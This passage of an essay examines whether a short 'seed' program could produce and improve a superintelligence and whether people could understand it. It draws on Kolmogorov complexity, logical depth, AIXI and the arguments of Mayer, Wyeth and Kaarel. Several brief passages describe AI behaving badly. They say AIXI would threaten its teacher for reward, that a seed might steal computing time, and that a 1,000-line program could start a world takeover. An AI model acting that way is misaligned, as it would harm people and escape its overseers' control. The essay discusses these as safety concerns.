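$$x_1 = 1 - p(\text{nothing}), \qquad x_{k+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_k)$$

Suppose that $p$ first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence starts with 1 because $p$ guessed 0, and the next digit is 0 because $p$ then guesses 1. The result is 101010…, which is easy to continue, yet $p$ gets every digit wrong. Adding a rule for alternating digits doesn't help, because the same construction applied to the improved predictor gives a new sequence that it also gets wrong every time.

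The sequence is also hardly more complex than the predictor. A program can print it by running $p$ and flipping each answer, so $K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$. But $p$ never learns $\omega$, so if $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then $K(\omega) > n$. Together, these inequalities give $n < K(p) + c$, which is the theorem.

This limit is nearly exact. Legg also describes a predictor of about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits that does learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It runs all programs of at most $n$ bits side by side and predicts the next digit using one whose output matches the digits so far. To determine when to stop waiting for the others, it needs the number of programs that print forever. No general method can compute that number, so the programmer has to supply it, and writing it down takes about $n$ bits, which is nearly all of the predictor's length.

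The theorem is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences made to defeat them, so it doesn't show that generality always requires a long program. A simple program can still learn very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that begins with a billion random digits and then continues with zeros forever, although that sequence has a complexity of about a billion bits.

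Legg himself shows how unusual the hard-to-predict sequences are. A single short program can, after seeing $n$ digits, run every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predict the next digit by copying the first one whose output matches the digits so far. This predictor learns every sequence that some program prints quickly enough, meaning that from some point on the program always reaches the $n$th digit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. A sequence can defeat the predictor only if every program that prints it takes at least $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th digit for infinitely many $n$. At $n = 300$, that is about $2\times10^{90}$ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the processes that matter to a seed are ones that nature or people can carry out in a reasonable time, Legg's theorem is no reason to think that predicting them takes a long program.

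The sceptic still has a partial argument, because that short predictor is extremely slow. Legg points out that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time. For any fast predictor, some sequence that is nearly as fast to compute will contradict its predictions. So a program that handles a wide range of sequences has to be either long or slow, and a short seed would have to be slow. In practice, the seed may rarely meet a process designed to contradict it, though an opponent with a copy of its code could try to build one.

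The theorem also assumes the predictor has no information except the sequence, whereas a real system could consult a library before its next guess.

Legg adds that people cannot use mathematics to identify the most powerful predictors. For any consistent set of axioms, there is a level of complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, above which nobody can use them to prove that a given program learns every sequence up to that level. He concludes that people must come to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. This suggests that people would find a seed by trial and error, if they find one at all. But his result concerns proofs of success on every sequence, and nobody needs such a proof to see that a program works well on the problems it is given.

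### Can a program write something better than itself?

Another argument from Kolmogorov complexity tries to rule out self-improvement directly. If a program $p$ reads an input $x$ and writes a new program $q$, then

$$K(q) \le K(p, x) + c,$$

because anyone with $p$ and $x$ can produce $q$ by running one on the other. With no input, the successor can be only slightly more complex than the original. If a more intelligent program must be more complex, the argument goes, no program can write a successor much more intelligent than itself.

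The inequality is correct, but a better program can be simpler. Suppose one program predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by storing a hundred measured positions and drawing straight lines between them. Another program stores only the starting position, the starting velocity and the Moon's gravity, and computes a parabola. The second is more accurate and much shorter. A program can also be long because it contains megabytes of wrong data.

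A more careful version of the argument assumes that $p$ is the *shortest* program with its level of skill, so every program with more skill must be at least as long. But the first seed people write is very unlikely to be the shortest possible, so it would have plenty of room to improve. Even the shortest program might work by building a successor and running it. It would be odd to credit the original program with everything the successor does and conclude that no self-improvement had happened.

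The argument also leaves out the time a program needs to run. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. The code that trains it for one game differs from the code that trains it for $10^{20}$ games only in the few characters that set the number of games. If the program gets its random numbers from a fixed formula, the two trained players have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, yet one is a beginner and the other would presumably beat anyone alive. Someone with unlimited time could keep training the first until it became the second, but the difference matters to anyone who needs a strong player soon.

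The argument is partly right, because self-improvement can't replace facts that have to come from outside. But people who expect a seed program to improve itself can accept this. A program usually hasn't worked out everything that follows from what it knows, or read everything it could. It can get better at both, or do them faster.

### What a long run adds

If the trained AlphaZero has hardly more Kolmogorov complexity than its code, it would be useful to have a measure of what the training added. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed one in 1988, called logical depth. In a common form, the depth of an object $x$ is the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most $s$ bits longer than the shortest one:

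$$\text{depth}_s(x) = \min\{\,\text{time}(p) : L(p) = x,\ |p| \le K_L(x) + s\,\}$$

The allowance of $s$ bits stops the result from depending on an extremely slow program that is only one bit shorter than a fast one.

An object is deep if it has a short description but no quick way to get from the description to the object. A million sevens in a row is shallow because a short program prints it almost immediately. A million random digits are also shallow, despite their high complexity, because a program that contains them can print them at once. A program that contains a deep object could also print it immediately, but that program doesn't count because it exceeds the length allowance.

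So if no program of about the same length produces AlphaZero's final network much faster, the long training has added depth to the network but almost no complexity. Similarly, the program in the previous section that searches for a superintelligence can be so short because it relies almost entirely on a long running time.

Sceptics have a better argument from logical depth than from Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett proved a "slow growth law", roughly that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process has only a tiny chance of doing so. If every superintelligence is very deep, then a short program with nothing deep to start from must run for a very long time to produce one, however clever the program is.

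But a seed that can read could use the results of billions of years of evolution and thousands of years of culture without repeating the work. Human writing comes from that history, so it is probably deep. This makes it valuable for more than its facts, which fits Hanson's view. Nobody knows how much of the required depth it would supply, and no program can compute depth in general.

### Are the problems themselves too hard?

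Some sceptics accept that an AI could improve itself but think the difficulty of the problems would soon stop it. Computational complexity theory, which is a different subject from Kolmogorov complexity, studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The travelling salesman problem, a standard example, asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Every known method that always finds the exact answer requires explosively more work in the worst cases as the number of cities grows.

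The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue against an intelligence explosion. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence $N$ takes $N^2$ units of effort, and that an AI has intelligence 2, twice that of the team that built it. With twice the team's effort, it can design a mind of intelligence $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, about 70% of its own. That mind could design one of about 1.19, and so on down towards 1. Naam thought the real difficulty might grow even faster, as it does in simulating molecules exactly, where the work grows exponentially with the size of the molecule.

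In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies that an AI would not have to settle for a successor with 70% of its intelligence, because it could copy itself and get 100% with almost no effort. Naam's model makes more sense if it means that each extra unit of computing yields a smaller improvement. But these shrinking improvements can still add up to a large one, especially if the AI can get more computing.

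Gwern reconstructs the wider argument as a chain of premises, and he thinks each one is doubtful. The premises are that the important problems are in the hard complexity classes, that even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, that slightly larger solutions bring slightly larger rewards, and that these rewards have little effect in the long run.

Complexity theory's most discouraging results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while people mostly want good answers in typical cases. Researchers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. The theory also ignores constant factors, so one machine can be a thousand times faster than another even though difficulty grows at the same rate for both.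 As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put it, robots that wanted to defeat humanity would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not an efficient way to solve every hard problem.

Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. Ignoring draws, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess on larger and larger boards is also among the hard problems, but that didn't stop programs from beating human players.

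He makes the same point with a looser comparison to animals. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Each additional neuron probably helped less than the one before, yet the difference was enough for people to take control of most of the planet.

Gwern's reply refutes the claim that hard problems make every AI weak, but it doesn't show that a seed would improve quickly. The length of the program doesn't affect this argument, because a hard problem is as hard for a gigabyte of code as for a kilobyte. The outcome depends on how the difficulty of designing better minds grows with their intelligence, which nobody has measured. If it grows with the square of their intelligence, a million times more computing allows a thousandfold increase in intelligence. If it doubles with each added unit of intelligence, the same increase in computing adds only about twenty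 units. Naam's assumption of fixed resources fits a seed confined to one desktop computer, but not one that can buy or steal time on others.

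## The case that a short program could be fully understood

Even if a short seed exists, its length doesn't determine whether the people who wrote it would understand it. Some researchers think people could understand a compact program for intelligence if they wrote it deliberately, because they would need a reason for every part. In contrast, training sets a neural network's weights automatically, so nobody needs a reason for each one. Supporters of this view add that people who understood their program would have a better chance of making it safe.

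This argument applies only when people write the intelligent part themselves. It doesn't cover the program described earlier that searches for a superintelligence, because its author would understand the search but not what it finds.

### Chess and unlimited computing power

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay arguing that a man was hidden inside the Mechanical Turk, a machine that seemed to play chess. He was right about the man, but he also argued, wrongly, that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows from the one before, whereas "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other", because the opponent is free to choose. The entry on the Turk at Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, credits Poe with recognizing that chess is hard for a computer because the number of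 possible moves explodes.

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play chess perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every possible game has ended. Then it works backwards, choosing its best move on each of its turns and assuming the opponent will choose the opponent's best move. The search is finite because the rules stop a game from going on forever. But Shannon estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ possible games, so the machine could never finish. He therefore also described a faster method, which looks a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by features such as the number of pieces left.

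The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match 47 years later. Faster hardware and new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning both helped. With pruning, if one move guarantees a draw and the first reply the program examines to another move wins the opponent a queen for nothing, the program can often reject the second move without examining the other replies.

Yudkowsky calls Shannon's first step unbounded analysis. Someone who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what solving it involves. Poe was confused in this way about chess. After 1950, people knew what a chess program had to do and needed to find a way to do it with less computation.

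In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2020) explains why assuming unlimited computing power is a good way to find the hard parts of a problem. Removing the limit can't make a problem harder, because any solution that works on a real computer also works on an unlimited one. So if nobody can solve the problem even without the limit, more computing power won't be enough. He warns that the failure of one method with unlimited computing power proves little, since a different method might succeed.

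The reverse doesn't hold, because someone can write down an unbounded solution and still learn nothing from it. Suppose a designer wants a seed that builds only successors it has good reason to trust. With unlimited computing, the seed could simulate each successor exactly and check everything it would do. But a program that can fully simulate its successor has to be more powerful than the successor, and the seed is meant to build something better than itself, so this solution assumes away the hard part of the problem.

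### AIXI

The best-known unbounded solution for general intelligence is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It describes an agent that can face any environment a computer could simulate, without knowing beforehand which one it is in. In each cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. This continues until a final cycle $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice in one line:

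$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- Each $q$ is a program that might be running the agent's world. $U$ is a universal computer, which runs $q$ on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs whose output matches everything the agent has seen so far, together with the particular future it is considering.
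- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, so $2^{-\ell(q)}$ gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ are the planning. At each future step, the agent averages over what the world might do and then takes the action with the highest expected total.

Suppose a lever has paid out on every second pull for 100 pulls. A 50-bit program for "it pays on every second pull" fits this record, and so does a 60-bit program for "it does so until pull 100, then never again". The shorter program gets $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as much weight, so AIXI predicts that the pattern will continue. If the lever stops paying, the shorter program no longer fits the record, and AIXI rules it out permanently.

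AIXI plans much like Shannon's perfect chess player, except that it averages over possible worlds instead of assuming a perfect opponent. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter calls AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at, just as full search is for chess programs.

The weights depend on the programming language in the same way as Kolmogorov complexity does, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the dependence as slight.

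Unlike Shannon's search, AIXI isn't computable. Neither is the measure of intelligence on which it gets the highest possible score, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes. Hutter says AIXI is "only limit-computable", which means that a program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but no one can tell when it has settled. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he gives a computable version that runs every program up to a chosen length for a chosen time and uses the one with the best output. With a length limit of 100 bits, it would run about $10^{30}$ programs for each action.

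Researchers have also built approximations that run on ordinary computers. One considers a much smaller class of possible worlds and samples some futures instead of checking them all. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules.

### What the formula taught

AIXI shows that learning and planning can be stated separately and then combined, and that a complete description of a very capable agent can be short. Worryingly, the formula contains a reward but nothing about what people want, so AIXI would threaten its teacher if doing so would bring more reward. Hutter includes this among the behaviours to consider. Yudkowsky credits AIXI with being the first fully specified design in which people could point to exactly where it fails to share human values.

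This is good evidence for the view that a short program could be fully understood. Even though nobody can run this program, a reader of the formula can predict a kind of misbehaviour, explain why it would happen, and see which term to change.

But the formula leaves a lot out. It treats the agent as separate from its world, with only actions going out and observations and rewards coming in, so no program $q$ in the sum can represent the agent destroying the computer that runs it by dropping an anvil on it. A seed that rewrites itself is part of the world it acts on, and AIXI gives little guidance about that case. The formula also doesn't specify what should replace the reward. Yudkowsky thinks people don't yet know how to write a program that would be a *good* AI even with unlimited computing power, so by his own test they are still confused about that problem.

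Twelve years after he proposed AIXI, Hutter also could not say how it would behave in human society. He called the subject "essentially unexplored terrain" and listed questions such as whether AIXI would commit suicide, which he thought would depend on its upbringing, and whether a pure reward maximizer would be friendly or a psychopath.

Hutter argues that intelligence may have a simple description by comparing it with fractals. Repeating the rule $z \to z^2 + c$ produces endlessly intricate pictures. The comparison supports his point that the description could be short, but it counts against the hope of understanding an intelligent program by reading it, since people discovered most of what those pictures look like by running the rule.

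People can also fully understand the unbounded solution to a problem without understanding the practical program they eventually use. Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if one algorithm learned hundreds of old arcade games by trial and error. Within three years DeepMind had a program that learned dozens of them, but it used a neural network, which people didn't understand in the way they understood the ideal solution.

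### Mayer and QuickSort

Johannes Mayer, who works on AI alignment, thinks people should avoid that outcome by writing the practical program themselves. In *Where are the people building AGI in the non-dumb way?*, he says he was baffled that nobody he had met was working on this. His model is QuickSort, a standard method for sorting a list. It picks one item, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, then does the same to each side.

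Anyone who reads QuickSort's code can see that the output contains exactly the same items as the input, because the program only moves them around. A careful reader can also work out when it will be slow. If it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, nothing moves to the left, so each round puts only one item in place. Sorting a million items then takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a shuffled list takes about 25 million on average. Picking an item at random makes the slow case extremely unlikely. So a reader can predict what QuickSort will do, explain why, and change it with a known effect.

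Mayer admits that a program with general intelligence would be far more complicated, but he is "pretty sure" that someone could write one that people can understand in the same way. It would consist of components made of smaller components, down to a few instructions that do one clear job. Someone who understood each component could work out how it behaves inside a larger one.

A programmer who replied to Mayer guessed, from interviewing many developers, that fewer than 5% really understand QuickSort, including the slow cases. Mayer answered that the others had probably never tried, and that he could probably work out the slow cases from the code in an hour. If an hour is about right for ten lines, the 25,000 lines that fit in a megabyte would take 2,500 hours, or a little over a year of full-time work, which a small team could do. Reading the seven billion weights of a modest language model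 at one per second would take more than 220 years and would teach the reader almost nothing. The estimate for the code is optimistic, though, because it assumes the parts don't interact in ways that someone would miss by reading them one at a time.

Yudkowsky draws a similar contrast when he describes large neural networks as "giant inscrutable matrices". But he doesn't think writing the code by hand would make an AI safe, as his view of AIXI shows.

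One of Mayer's own examples shows that code isn't automatically clear. Some neural networks have learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They use Fourier transforms, which in effect turn the numbers into waves. Mayer points out that this method would be harder to understand than the obvious one even if it were written in Python. The obvious program is easy to understand because a person chose a simple method, and copying the network's method into code would lose that advantage.

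Mayer's biggest difficulty is that an intelligent program must know a lot about the world. In *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, he proposes to keep the algorithms fixed and let only the program's model of the world change. He accepts that this model would be hard to understand because of its size. But he thinks people who understood the code that builds it could force the model to have certain properties, much as programmers keep code readable by banning the "goto" instruction, which lets a program jump to any other line.

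He gives two other examples in the comments on *Goal: Understand Intelligence*. Programmers could limit how many steps ahead the program searches, or let it use only the concepts it needs for its task, so that it might be unable to think about manipulating people. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that such limits wouldn't reliably separate safe plans from dangerous ones.

Mayer's argument also assumes fixed algorithms, so it applies only to a seed that improves by learning more while its code stays the same. If the seed rewrites its own code, its programmers understand only the first version, and if it builds separate successors, they understand only the builder.

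### Understanding as compression

Some philosophers and computer scientists think understanding is closely connected to short descriptions. Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression". In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) defend the weaker claim that understanding makes compression possible but is not the same thing. On their account, someone understands a subject if they have a mental model of how its parts are related that lets them predict it. They then don't need to store separately whatever the model predicts.

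Their main example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws. If $D$ is the data, $M$ is the model and $L$ is length in bits, the model compresses the data when

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

Here $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of whatever the model fails to predict. Suppose a catalogue has 7,000 positions of 20 bits each, which is 140,000 bits. If a model of 10,000 bits predicts every position closely enough that each correction takes 5 bits, the model and corrections together take 45,000 bits.

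Queloz and Beckmann consider two cases that seem to show compression without understanding. A stenographer could make Brahe's catalogue much shorter by copying it in shorthand, and a program could do so by zipping it, without either learning anything about planets. They reply that both have found real patterns, but in the notation rather than the sky. Shorthand will work on other texts, but it won't predict where Venus will be next month. So it matters which patterns a short description uses, as well as how short it is.

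They also discuss a case in which a shorter description is harder to use. Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and the rest with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where $A \uparrow B$ means "not both $A$ and $B$". They can then derive all the logic of such statements from a single axiom. But the simple statement "$A$ or $B$" becomes

$$(A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B)$$

and longer statements quickly become unreadable. The single symbol is a real discovery about logic, yet it makes everyday reasoning harder.

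A short program won't necessarily be clear. A search for the *shortest* intelligent program might well return something as hard to understand as the logicians' single axiom.

Queloz and Beckmann also explain why human understanding tends to be simple. People have to show others that they understand something and have to teach it, so they prefer ideas that are easy to state. Training puts no such pressure on a neural network, so it develops what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. Supporters of written AI can argue that a team writing a program together has to explain it to one another, so the program will probably consist of ideas that people can explain. If so, being written by people does more to make a program understandable than being short.

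The formula still leaves out the work needed to use a model, because it counts only bits. Someone who has a seed's source code and all its inputs needs no extra bits to describe what it does, so by this measure the code is a perfect model of the seed's behaviour. But if the only way to find out what the program will do over a month is to run it for a month, the people who wrote it can't usefully predict its behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann do require that a person be able to work with a model in their head, but the formula represents this only through the model's length.

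### Succinct algorithms as explanations

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, connects short descriptions with explanation more directly. He defines an algorithm as a diagram of steps, which a program implements by filling in the details of each step. For example, in Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others, one step might be "take the remainder", which a program can do by repeated subtraction or in some other way.

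A program has a succinct algorithm if it implements a diagram much smaller than itself. The diagram's size must be at most $f(n)$ for a program of size $n$, where $f(n)/n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. If $f(n) = \sqrt{n}$, a program of 100 million symbols can have a succinct algorithm only if it implements a diagram of size at most 10,000. Seiller suggests that a neural network with a succinct algorithm would be explainable in a strong sense, because people could describe how it works at a much higher level than that of its weights.

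Supporters of written AI want a short account of how a system works, which is more demanding than low Kolmogorov complexity. A short training program and its data describe the network they produce, but they don't show how the network answers a question. A short recipe for making a system can exist without a short account of how it works, and the recipe is much easier to get.

Seiller also argues that the proportion of programs with succinct algorithms tends to zero as programs get larger, by the same counting argument that shows most strings have no short description. He concludes that people shouldn't expect a typical setting of a network's weights to have a succinct algorithm. But trained networks are far from typical settings, and in a few small cases researchers have recovered a simple program from a trained network. His result is a reason not to assume that a succinct algorithm exists,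 but it is weak evidence about any particular trained network.

His definition also needs a limit on what counts as a step. A step can currently represent any program, so a diagram with one arrow labelled "do what this program does" would count as a succinct algorithm for any program. The counting result needs a fixed procedure for turning diagrams into programs, which Seiller assumes when he makes the connection with Kolmogorov complexity. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) identifies the same danger in explanations of neural networks, where calling a component "a mathematical function" is correct but trivial. It therefore scores an explanation on its length and on how much information people would need to add to recover the network's real behaviour.

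*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) shows that a completely faithful explanation of a system can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does the same thing, because anyone with the explanation can turn it into such a program by adding a fixed amount of code. If the shortest such program is gigabytes long, no person will ever read a complete explanation of the system. A system whose behaviour comes from a megabyte of code avoids this obstacle, although one that has also learned gigabytes of facts may not.

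Whether a short and faithful explanation is useful depends on who needs it and what for. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) requires an explanation to be accurate, in a language its audience understands, and good enough for its purpose. A seed's source code is accurate and programmers can read it, which may be enough for someone fixing a bug. Someone deciding whether to connect the seed to the internet needs to know what it will do after months of learning. They can learn this from the code only if its authors can work out the consequences without running it.

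## The case that a short specification leaves the result opaque

The programmers who write a seed may understand every line of its source code and still be unable to say what it will become. A capable system gets most of its knowledge from the world, so most of what makes it work isn't in the code.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give the example of networks that recognize objects in photographs. Fewer than 100 lines of code define such a network and how it learns, and students learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can look up each weight and follow each step of the calculation, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

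Lillicrap and Kording think some skills can't be compressed into a few rules. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Go seems to need a huge number of rules, and a player who knows any small set of them could still improve a lot by learning the rest. They put the number of reasonably likely Go games at $10^{1600}$, from 800 moves with 100 plausible choices each. A rule that eliminates half of those games leaves about $10^{1599.7}$.

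The knowledge needed to recognize objects is hard to compress because much of it consists of particular facts that nobody could work out from a general principle. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, so even 100 bytes about each would take up three megabytes, which is already too much for a short program.

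Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be summarized the way physics summarizes a gas, using temperature and pressure instead of tracking every molecule. Gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each brain cell may be unique and carry effects of experience going back to birth. A rough summary might still predict something simple, such as eye movements.

They don't conclude that the hundred lines are useless. Someone who wants to build a different network learns more from the training code than from the finished weights. So a short program does give its readers real understanding, but only of how the system learns.

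### Where the facts go

Byrnes makes a similar point in a comment on Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). He asks whether a fact such as "tires are usually black" is in the source code of a supposedly readable AI. If it is, the programmers must also have written in a vast number of similar facts, which he thinks is unrealistic, and the code would be too complicated to read anyway. If it isn't, the code must be an algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm may be simple and readable, but so was the one that produced the language model GPT-3, which Yudkowsky has always considered inscrutable.

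A short seed has no room for all those facts, so it has to learn them.

A learner's knowledge could still be well organized. In a later discussion of the dilemma, one participant suggested that people might have hoped for an algorithm that stores each concept in a known format and uses it in a known way. People could then look up the entry for tires even among a billion entries, much as a librarian can find a book without having read the whole library. Mayer's plan to force a program's model of the world to have certain properties reflects a similar hope.

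So Byrnes's dilemma shows that the facts end up in a learned model, but it doesn't show that the model must be unreadable. To show that, we need a further argument that a successful learner won't keep its knowledge in a tidy format.

### Glass boxes that turn black

Wyeth argues that a short specification can leave the result opaque, though he calls his argument "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". He uses the term "glass box" for a program whose workings people can see, ideally an elegant one with careful comments that explain how it reasons and decides. He thinks an intelligent program can start from a simple "kernel" but tends to become very complicated as it approaches the best possible performance.

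Wyeth's most familiar evidence is deep learning. The algorithms for training and running a transformer are fairly simple, but a large network becomes extremely complicated as it learns. Wyeth also cites Legg's theorem that learning to predict every complex sequence takes a complex predictor. He argues that a transformer's simple training code is not a counterexample, because people use the trained language model, which is highly complex. But Legg's theorem covers sequences designed to defeat the predictor, so it only weakly supports a claim about ordinary tasks.

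Wyeth also argues from compression. A file made as short as possible has no pattern left that could shorten it further, so it looks random. If understanding is a form of compression, a mind that understood the world extremely well would look like noise from the outside, though the right machine could run it.

This argument can't explain why people find today's networks hard to read, because those networks are far from fully compressed. Researchers can delete most of their weights with little loss in performance. A mind that has to act quickly also has a reason not to compress its knowledge completely, since the shortest description of something can be very slow to use. Still, the argument is a reason to doubt that compressing a system further will make it clearer.

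### Blum's speedup theorem

Wyeth's remaining reason is a theorem that the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in 1967. Blum proved that some problems a computer can solve have no fastest program. The blog Computational Complexity (2005) describes a problem for which any program that takes $t(n)$ steps can be replaced by one that takes only $\log t(n)$. That program can be replaced by a still faster one, and so on without end.

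In general, let $\Phi_M(x)$ be the time that program $M$ takes on input $x$. For any computable function $r$, there is a problem such that every program $M$ that solves it has a rival $N$ with

$$r(x, \Phi_N(x)) \le \Phi_M(x)$$

for all but finitely many inputs $x$. The logarithm example uses $r(x,t) = 2^t$. The theorem also holds for memory.

The proof constructs a problem on which fast programs fail. Let $T(h)$ be a tower of $h$ twos, so that $T(3) = 2^{2^2} = 16$, $T(4) = 2^{16} = 65{,}536$ and $T(5) = 2^{65{,}536}$. Taking the base-2 logarithm removes one level of the tower. The proof then numbers all possible programs and defines the correct answer for each input $n$ as follows.

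1. Run every program $i$ with a number below $n$ on the input $n$, for at most $T(n-i)$ steps.
2. Find the lowest-numbered program that finishes in time and is not yet crossed off.
3. Choose an answer different from that program's, and cross the program off.

If program $i$ finishes within $T(n-i)$ steps on infinitely many inputs, the procedure eventually reaches it and contradicts it. So if program $i$ solves the problem, it must take more than $T(n-i)$ steps on all but finitely many inputs.

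But the procedure crosses off each program at most once, so the first $k$ programs affect only finitely many answers. A solver that stores those answers in a table, and a list of which of the first $k$ programs get crossed off, doesn't need to run those programs. Its longest remaining run takes only $T(n-k-1)$ steps. With a large enough $k$, it beats program $i$ by more than a logarithm, and a solver with a bigger table beats it in turn.

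This fits Wyeth's picture in two ways. First, the faster solvers are longer, because they contain bigger tables. Second, no general method can fill in the tables, because that would require knowing whether a program will ever finish in time on some later input. So there are better programs that nobody can find systematically. According to Asperti's *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework*, the theorem's main corollary is that problems don't, in general, have an inherent complexity.

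Wyeth uses the theorem only to show that an endless series of improvements is possible. The theorem gives no reason to think that intelligence is like Blum's artificial problem, which takes impossibly long to solve even for small inputs.

In 2001, however, Hutter described a single short program that solves any precisely stated problem about as fast as any program that provably solves it within a provable time, apart from a constant factor and some fixed extra running time. Sheffield (2023), in *asymptotes in asymptotics*, explains that the result must require provability because it would otherwise contradict Blum's theorem. So if people can prove that the good methods for a problem work, a short program can nearly match them on large inputs without becoming more complicated. But the fixed extra running time is so large that Hutter's program is useless in practice, so the result doesn't undermine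 Wyeth's picture for programs that have to run on real computers.

Wyeth concludes that a short algorithm for intelligence probably exists. But he also concludes that the algorithm would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise, so starting from a short program might not make the result any safer. He suspects the simplest algorithms would also suffer from inner optimization. He calls pursuing brevity for its own sake "AGI code golf", after the competitive pastime of writing the shortest possible program. He still thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence would probably help, because people could choose more wisely what the program optimizes.

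### Kaarel's thousand lines

In *An Advent of Thought* (2025), a set of notes on thinking and AI alignment, Kaarel says almost in passing that he is "pretty sure" a 1,000-line Python program could start a world takeover from a 2024 laptop with internet access. He expects the takeover to happen fairly quickly and lead to some kind of technologically advanced future. The laptop would do most of the computing until late in the run-up.

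A program of that length is well under a megabyte. Kaarel doesn't say how it would work or give a separate argument that it exists. He says he typically gives his individual claims a probability of at least 85%, but also expects a number of them to turn out to be nonsense. Internet access makes his claim easier to believe, since the program could read what people have written and perhaps download a trained model.

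He mentions the program while arguing that "understanding a thing is generally much harder than specifying it". His example is a cube. The coordinates of its eight corners, $(\pm1, \pm1, \pm1)$, describe it completely, but few people can see from them that rotating a cube is mathematically the same as shuffling four objects. The objects are the four long diagonals that join opposite corners. A cube has 24 rotations, because any of six faces can go on top and the cube can then point in four directions. Each rotation shuffles the diagonals in a different way, and four objects have $4\times3\times2\times1 = 24$ orders, so the rotations produce every possible order.

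The gap between knowing a specification and understanding its result is wider for things that keep growing. If we ignore quantum mechanics, someone who knew the position and momentum of every atom when evolution began would have a complete starting description, but they still wouldn't know what evolution would be doing billions of years later. Kaarel thinks a mind is an especially difficult case because it actively looks for new ways to think.

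Kaarel therefore rejects the hope that a system can have a fixed structure that people understand, with learning only adding content. Mayer's plan to keep the algorithms fixed and change only the model of the world has this form. Kaarel's simplest example is a system with fixed mathematical axioms and a simple rule for deducing new truths, where only the list of known truths grows. He thinks that, at least to a very good approximation, either such a system will need more computing power than could fit in our galaxy to get anywhere, or its builders won't really understand how it works.

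He argues that plain deduction is far too slow to prove interesting theorems, so a successful system must find better ways to think. Those ways of thinking then explain its success much better than its original structure does, and designers who prevent the system from adopting them will cripple it.

Kaarel argues that inventing new mathematical objects would change how a system thinks, even if its designers intended the objects only as things to reason about. To think well about such objects, a mind has to think *in terms of* them. A student new to linear algebra may translate each problem into more familiar terms, while someone who knows the subject thinks directly in vectors and linear maps.

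For the same reason, he thinks calling a practical mind an approximation of an ideal such as AIXI explains little. Human history could count as an approximate algorithm for predicting the weather, since evolution produced people, who invented language, physics and computers, and eventually wrote good weather simulations. But calling it that leaves out almost everything that made the forecasts possible.

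Kaarel finds it plausible that no system with a fixed, understandable structure will ever be competitive. He is less sure that such a system couldn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem if it had a galaxy's worth of computing and no hints. His case rests mostly on analogies with how people do mathematics.

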